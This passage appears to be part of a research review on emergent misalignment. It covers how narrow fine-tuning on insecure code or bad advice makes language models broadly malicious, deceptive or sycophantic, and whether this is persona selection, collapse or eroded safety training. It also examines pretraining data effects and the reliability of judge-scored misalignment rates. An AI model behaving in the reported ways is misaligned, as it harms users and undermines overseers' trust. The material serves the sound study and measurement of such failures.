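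Nadaf also tested whether the model treats bad data as evidence about its author. Bad advice about medicine could come from an ignorant doctor, but bad advice about medicine, finance, sports and code is stronger evidence that the author is generally reckless. If the model reasons this way, the same amount of bad data should do more damage when it covers all four domains. By one measure it did, because training on the mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned replies by 12.6 more than merging four separately trained models did. But when Nadaf also counted the change in the aligned replies, the difference reversed to −9.2. The judged rate of misaligned replies was 26.9% for the mixture and 15.4% on average for single domains, a gap that could be due to chance. So the prediction has at best weak support, though Nadaf's result is a reason for developers not to rely on variety to dilute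 bad data.

These results come from one 14-billion-parameter model and one fine-tuning method, and they concern bad advice. Nadaf's own fine-tuning on insecure code produced too little misalignment to test the effect of removing anything. Nadaf also found the subspace in a model that had already been trained as an assistant, and that training could have created or sharpened the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers. Nadaf considers repeating the extraction on a base model the most valuable remaining measurement.

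### Damage instead of selection

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* offers a competing interpretation of the toxic persona feature. On the selection view, the model keeps all its characters and the Assistant shifts toward a darker one. On the collapse view, fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, so that concepts such as "assistant", "helpful" and "harmful" blur together. A feature for villains could become more active in either case.

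In the study, four model families answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing each of 100 characters, ten times per question. The study compared the original models with copies trained on insecure code and on secure code. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the rating scale rose from 19% to 73% after insecure code and to 48% after secure code. A measure of how consistently a character answered the same question fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. The models showed no clear loss of general ability, and GPT-4o still perfectly followed a simple instruction to look up and return a number.

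Moving the Assistant closer to a villain wouldn't obviously make a tour guide's moral opinions more extreme, so these results suggest damage. The secure-code results suggest that much of the damage comes from fine-tuning on code in general. Insecure code adds to it but doesn't account for most of the loss of consistency.

The study also looked for collapse in the activations of Qwen3-235B. It had the model read prompts for 1,000 characters and computed the participation ratio of the resulting activations:

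PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the amount of variation among the characters along one direction. If the variation is equal along n directions and absent elsewhere, the ratio is n. Moving every character the same distance toward a villain would not change it. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than in the secure-code model. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two fine-tuned models was only about half a point.

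This evidence is weak because it comes from only one training run for each kind of code, and both runs badly damaged Qwen3's ordinary answers. The answers' average coherence fell from 99 to 51 after insecure code and to 46 after secure code, so the comparison is between two models that often failed to write sensibly.

Another of the paper's results is harder to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning simply selects a character already in the model. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to the importance of care and fairness. Most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to nearly every moral value, including those two. A villain who lies on questionnaires would also give high ratings, so the character view can explain this result, but only if we choose that villain after seeing the answers.

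According to the paper, selection and collapse can happen together. The more collapse contributes, the less the fine-tuned model will resemble a villain played by the original model.

### What earlier training contributes

Emergent misalignment doesn't require earlier safety training, and safety training does little to prevent it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports an experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, with refusals filtered out of the training data. Before fine-tuning, 7% of this version's test answers were already misaligned, because of problems in a few areas such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o. Giordani describes emergent misalignment as the erosion of earlier safety training, but this result shows that erosion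 can't be the whole explanation. This version had still learned to be a helpful assistant, so the experiment doesn't rule out a role for assistant training in general.

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing pretraining alone. The researchers took models from the GPT-4o family that differed in how much computation had gone into pretraining. Each was lightly trained to answer in a chat format, then trained on either right or wrong advice about health and cars. The smallest models were incoherent and gave bad answers whichever advice they had learned from. Among the coherent models, misalignment from wrong advice generally increased with size. So a model needs very little assistant training to become broadly misaligned, and more pretraining makes it more susceptible. The experiment doesn't show whether the larger models had better representations of villains or, as the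 researchers propose, were quicker to generalize from any data.

Assistant training still seems to affect how much alignment a model loses. Among the open models Schreiber and Goldstein tested, those that started out better aligned lost more alignment after training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60, and the pattern held after they controlled for model size. They caution that the better-aligned models may just have been more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

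Some of the information about which questions a model will answer badly is there before assistant training. Zhang and colleagues predicted a fine-tuned model's scores from its starting activations, and their method also partly worked with activations from the base model.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked directly for the origin of a bad character. They examined 17 published copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B, saved throughout pretraining. A base model doesn't follow instructions to be evil, so they described a character named Alex who intends to cause harm and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbor's lost wallet. They extracted the evil vector by comparing these continuations with those for a harmless character.

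Researchers could extract a working vector for evil after only 0.22% of pretraining. The representation may have formed even earlier, because copies of the model from before that point couldn't write well enough for the method to work. Vectors extracted early in pretraining could steer the finished instruct model toward evil answers, although the earliest ones pointed in a noticeably different direction from the final ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3). Assistant training weakened the vector's effect on the model, mostly during the stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but didn't remove the vector.

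Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that personas form during pretraining, not in later training. This makes it more likely that Nadaf's subspace also formed during pretraining. But the two studies used different models, and being able to steer a model with an evil vector doesn't establish that fine-tuning on insecure code would use that vector.

Changing the pretraining data is a stronger test, because it can show whether the outcome depends on that data. Askin and colleagues did this on a small scale, using artificial tasks that each had an "aligned" and a "misaligned" kind of answer. They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, trained all the models to give aligned answers, and then fine-tuned each on a few misaligned ones. For an easy task, the share made little difference to how far misalignment spread. It mattered more for a harder task, which they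 attribute to the model needing pretraining examples to learn what the misaligned answers look like. Because the share never went below 32.5%, the experiment can't show what happens when pretraining contains no misaligned answers.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea on real text. They pretrained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying only the text about AI in the training data. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with discussion of AI and fictional characters such as HAL 9000 filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

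They then asked each base model to choose, as an AI assistant, between an aligned and a misaligned action. The questions came from articles and textbooks about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered only the situations from the articles.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
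| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Pretraining text can therefore change the kind of assistant character a model takes on, including in situations the documents didn't describe. The difference partly survived assistant training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the one pretrained on ordinary text, possibly because clear examples of bad behavior made it easier to train away.

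Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After assistant training, the models made misaligned choices 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively. A model may learn to represent an evil character very early, as the OLMo results suggest, but the character it expects an AI assistant to have may still be easy to change much later.

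Tice and colleagues report that better pretraining text did not prevent emergent misalignment when the models were then fine-tuned on narrowly unsafe data. Bayes' rule predicts this failure even if the pretraining text made a malicious Assistant much less likely. The drop from 45% misaligned choices to 9% divides the odds of a misaligned choice by about eight. If the odds the model assigns to a malicious Assistant fell by roughly the same factor, a few bad examples could make up the difference. In the earlier worked example, each vulnerable answer multiplied the odds of malice over carelessness by six, so two answers would be enough, and fine-tuning supplies thousands.

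The intervention also changed only what the models read about AI. They still read about war criminals, abusive men and fictional schemers, the kind of people that most activate the toxic persona feature. A model could have learned its malicious character from them even if every AI in its pretraining data had behaved well. To test that, researchers would have to remove the villains from the pretraining data and then fine-tune on insecure code. Vetter and colleagues, who identified documents of this kind, say that filtering or adding them during pretraining would have taken more computing power than they had. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end chip for training AI.

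## How far the measurements can be trusted

Nadaf's experiments, like most of the others, rely on a judge model to score sampled answers. If the scores mostly reflect the choice of judge, the test questions or a general loss of ability, the misalignment rates overstate the change in character to be predicted.

### Scoring the same answers again

For *Position*, researchers at ETH Zurich tested how much the rate depends on the scoring method. They took one set of answers from the copy of Llama 3.1 8B they had fine-tuned on unpopular tastes and scored it with two judge models, either counting or leaving out answers that scored exactly at a cutoff, such as 30 for alignment.

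| Judge | Scores on the cutoff left out | Scores on the cutoff counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 12.9% |

The highest rate is more than three times the lowest, although the answers are identical. For another model, fine-tuned on a legal dataset, the rate was 26.9% or 42.0% depending only on whether an alignment score of exactly 30 counted. About 15% of the answers must have scored exactly 30, probably because judges tend to give round numbers. Averaging over the judge's most likely scores instead gave 32.7% under both rules, because an average almost never falls exactly on 30.

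Averaging doesn't remove the judge's influence. Its standard instructions include a statement that the researcher is worried the model might be harmful to humans, which the ETH Zurich group considers leading. The group recommends using the rates only for relative comparisons.

Differences of a few percentage points between studies mean little. The model trained on unpopular tastes had a rate of 5.9% when scores were averaged, and another group reported 4.0% for insecure code, but a difference in scoring could account for the whole gap. Large differences within one study are more reliable. The original group scored GPT-4o the same way before and after fine-tuning, and the choice of cutoff could hardly explain a rise from almost no malicious answers to 20%.

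### How one model can have five misalignment rates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fine-tuned model gives 100 answers to each of ten questions. The judge scores 100 of the 1,000 answers below 30 for alignment, and 80 of those are replies to two questions. The judge also rates 300 answers incoherent, including 40 of the 100 low-scoring ones. Of the other 60 low-scoring answers, 25 are harmful only because the model has lost knowledge. For example, it might recommend mixing two cleaning products because it has lost the information that the mixture is poisonous.

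| What the researcher counts | Answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low alignment scores, all questions | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Low alignment scores, the two worst questions | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| Coherent answers with low scores, out of all answers | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
| Coherent answers with low scores, out of coherent answers | 60 of 700 | 8.6% |
| The same, without the mistakes due to lost knowledge | 35 of 700 | 5% |

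Reporting only the worst questions raises the rate and makes the change look broader than it is. This favors character-based prediction, since a change of character should affect answers on most subjects. The coherence requirement lowers the rate here, but dividing by only the coherent answers raises it. In *Position*, 54 misaligned answers are 5.9% of the 918 coherent ones but 4.5% of all 1,200.

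A loss of ability can lower the rate by garbling malicious answers, which the coherence requirement then removes, or raise it by producing fluent, dangerous mistakes that a judge takes for malice. Only the last row of the table measures malice, and a researcher who has only the judge's scores can't calculate that row.

### Measuring eight behaviors

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, by a team that includes some of the same researchers, introduces EMERGE, a benchmark built to separate these effects. It has 3,202 test items on eight behaviors: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. The team fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and left out any test item on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control copies on the same prompts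 with good answers.

For each behavior, the team calculates

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of the behavior before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterward. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that the model now always shows the behavior.

The harmful datasets produced an average shift of 0.233, against −0.023 for the controls. This is good evidence that the content of the answers causes most of the effect, because the control models had the same kind of fine-tuning and were tested on the same questions. The evidence is weaker for insecure code, the only dataset without a closely matched control. Its control is secure code, and the two datasets share less than 5% of their prompts. One model, Ministral 3 14B, shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control had a shift above 0.090. Some of that model's shift after training on insecure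 code may therefore come from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

The eight original questions can also miss changes caused by training on insecure code. Models trained on it gave, on average, no misaligned answers to those questions, but they shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. The discrimination items describe a scenario and invite a stereotyped guess about the people in it, when the right answer is that the scenario doesn't give enough information. The judges treat any unsupported choice of a group as stereotyping, so the models may have become prejudiced or just less willing to admit that they couldn't tell. Someone who expected the training to produce a malicious engineer would have had little reason to predict this change in particular.

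Two fine-tuned models with the same rate on the eight questions can still behave differently. In 68% of such pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. A forecaster could therefore predict the overall rate correctly and still be wrong about the model's character.

Deception had the largest average shift but is also one of the least reliable measurements. Before fine-tuning, the models gave deceptive answers to 40% to 70% of the items, and the formula for calculating the shift magnifies changes in behaviors that start out common. For Gemma 4 31B, an average rise of about 12 percentage points became a shift of 0.425.

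The judges also agreed only modestly with a human about deception. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Across all eight behaviors, each judge had a kappa of about 0.6 with the human but 0.80 with the other judge. Two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, so the 0.80 is only weak evidence that they are accurate. The kappas with the human are rough because one person did all the labeling and each behavior had only about 22 test answers. Li and colleagues' hand scoring correlated at 0.60 with their judge, which leaves similar room for error.

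### Loss of ability

If harmful answers came mainly from lost knowledge or skill, the character implied by the training data would explain little about them. To check this, the EMERGE team tested the models on multiple-choice science questions, math word problems and following instructions. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on these tests and had the largest shift, 0.565, so its shift may partly reflect lost ability. But Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much, 5.9 points, and shifted by only 0.217, while Qwen3 8B gained a point and shifted by 0.236.

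The team also compared the shift with the change in ability for the four behaviors where a model could fail through ignorance, such as hallucination and sycophancy. The correlation was −0.27 for hallucination and closer to zero for the other three, so lost ability seems to explain a small part of the effect in most models.

Fine-tuning made every model less coherent. In Qwen3 8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points, so its shifts describe only the answers that remained. To check whether this distorted the results, the team recalculated every shift using only items that both the original and the fine-tuned model had answered coherently. The new shifts correlated almost perfectly with the old ones. This rules out a change in which items were counted as the cause of the shifts, but not the possibility that the discarded answers would have been more malicious.

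### Erosion of safety training

Another explanation is that narrow fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training. Giordani concludes that training on insecure code degrades the internal structures that keep a model aligned. If so, a model can give harmful answers without taking on a new character. This would favor predicting from the training loss and the starting weights, because the damage needn't depend on who seems to have written the training answers.

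One critic of the original study noted in a forum discussion that its insecure-code and jailbroken models gave misaligned answers to the pre-registered questions at almost the same rate, 5.7% and 5.2%. The jailbroken model had only learned to stop refusing, so the similar rates favor the explanation that training on insecure code eroded the model's safety training. The insecure-code model did much worse on the eight selected questions, but the selection could have exaggerated the difference.

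A model that had simply lost its safety training should refuse fewer harmful requests. EMERGE found only small changes in the refusal rate, from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 4. Two Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often after fine-tuning but still shifted by about 0.22 toward misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that a model that had become misaligned on innocent questions showed no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests.

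The evidence on harmful requests is not entirely consistent, since the average shift on the StrongREJECT items in EMERGE was 0.226. Ministral probably accounts for much of that, because its shift on dangerous content (0.643) was more than twice that of any other model. Erosion may therefore matter a lot in some models and very little in others.

The EMERGE controls can't rule out that the misalignment comes from eroded safety training. Harmful answers work against that training and good answers reinforce it, so erosion would also make the harmful datasets do more damage. OpenAI's experiment with a version of GPT-4o that never refused is more informative, because that version became broadly misaligned even though it had no refusal behavior to erode.

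### Answer length and format

*An Emergent Mirage* tested how easily misalignment can appear and disappear. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three stages on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. One version learned from risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, while the other started and ended with safe answers and had risky ones in between. The paper sampled 50 answers to each of the eight original questions from every 25th saved copy of the model.

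The researchers concluded that answer length largely explained an early result in which realignment seemed fast and permanent. In that experiment, risky answers made the model misaligned, about 40 safe examples realigned it, and it then stayed aligned through a second round of risky answers. The researchers later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with safe answers of similar length to the risky ones, the second round of risky answers made the model misaligned again. They found similar trends with medical advice.

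This weakens a character-based reading of the first result, in which a few good examples had restored the familiar assistant, because answer length is poor evidence of an adviser's character. A loss-based explanation could be that 40 long answers contain more tokens to learn from than 40 short ones, although the experiment didn't test this.

Sensitivity to surface features fits similarity-based prediction better than character-based prediction, but Li and colleagues' distance measure would have missed this feature, because the risky and safe answers had the same prompts. Similarity-based prediction would need a measure that includes the form of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites a study by Craig Dickson in which the misalignment rate also depended heavily on the format of the response, as Li and colleagues' comparison of advice and code would suggest.

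The forum critic raised a related objection to a replication that had produced high rates of misalignment by training models on bad advice. Those models were both trained and tested on giving advice in plain English, so the critic thought that misalignment had spread across topics but not across kinds of task. A researcher who had worked on the replication replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting a pyramid scheme or a murder is a large jump. They disagree about how different two requests must be before the spread between them counts as broad. A measure of similarity could make that question more precise, but researchers would still have to choose where to draw the line.

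The evidence that emergent misalignment is brittle is also limited. *An Emergent Mirage* used one 14-billion-parameter model and concentrated on one dataset. The paper reproduced emergent misalignment and says its results don't imply the effect is absent, only that earlier demonstrations may overstate how robust it is.

### Replication across models

Replications in many models make it unlikely that emergent misalignment is a quirk of GPT-4o or of one group's data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, other groups have produced it across model families and sizes, even with a very small set of added weights. In EMERGE's tests, seven of the eight models became more misaligned on average, with shifts from 0.079 to 0.565. When the team recalculated the results with 15 combinations of cutoffs for alignment and coherence, models with similar scores sometimes swapped places in the ranking,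 but none moved more than one place.

The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which barely changed, with an average shift of 0.001. The team suggests that its unusual architecture may be responsible, because the added weights could modify the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. As with GPT-4o mini, no one could have predicted this from the data alone.

The eight behaviors also tended to rise together. After subtracting each dataset's average, the team calculated the participation ratio for behaviors, as described earlier for characters. It was 1.63 out of a possible 8, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the behavior labels. So a model that became more abusive than others trained on the same dataset usually became more sycophantic and more hostile to humans too.

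This supports the claim that the change is broad, but it doesn't identify the cause. Because the team subtracted the dataset averages, the pattern mostly reflects how strongly different models respond to the same data. A more malicious character, weaker safety training or a larger overall effect of fine-tuning could each produce it.

*Position* proposes that researchers who claim to know the cause of a behavior should have to change that cause, observe the predicted result and test rival explanations. Nadaf partly met this standard for models trained on bad advice by removing the persona subspace, and the effect was too large to be explained by a cutoff. Nadaf's insecure-code models were misaligned too rarely to run the same test.
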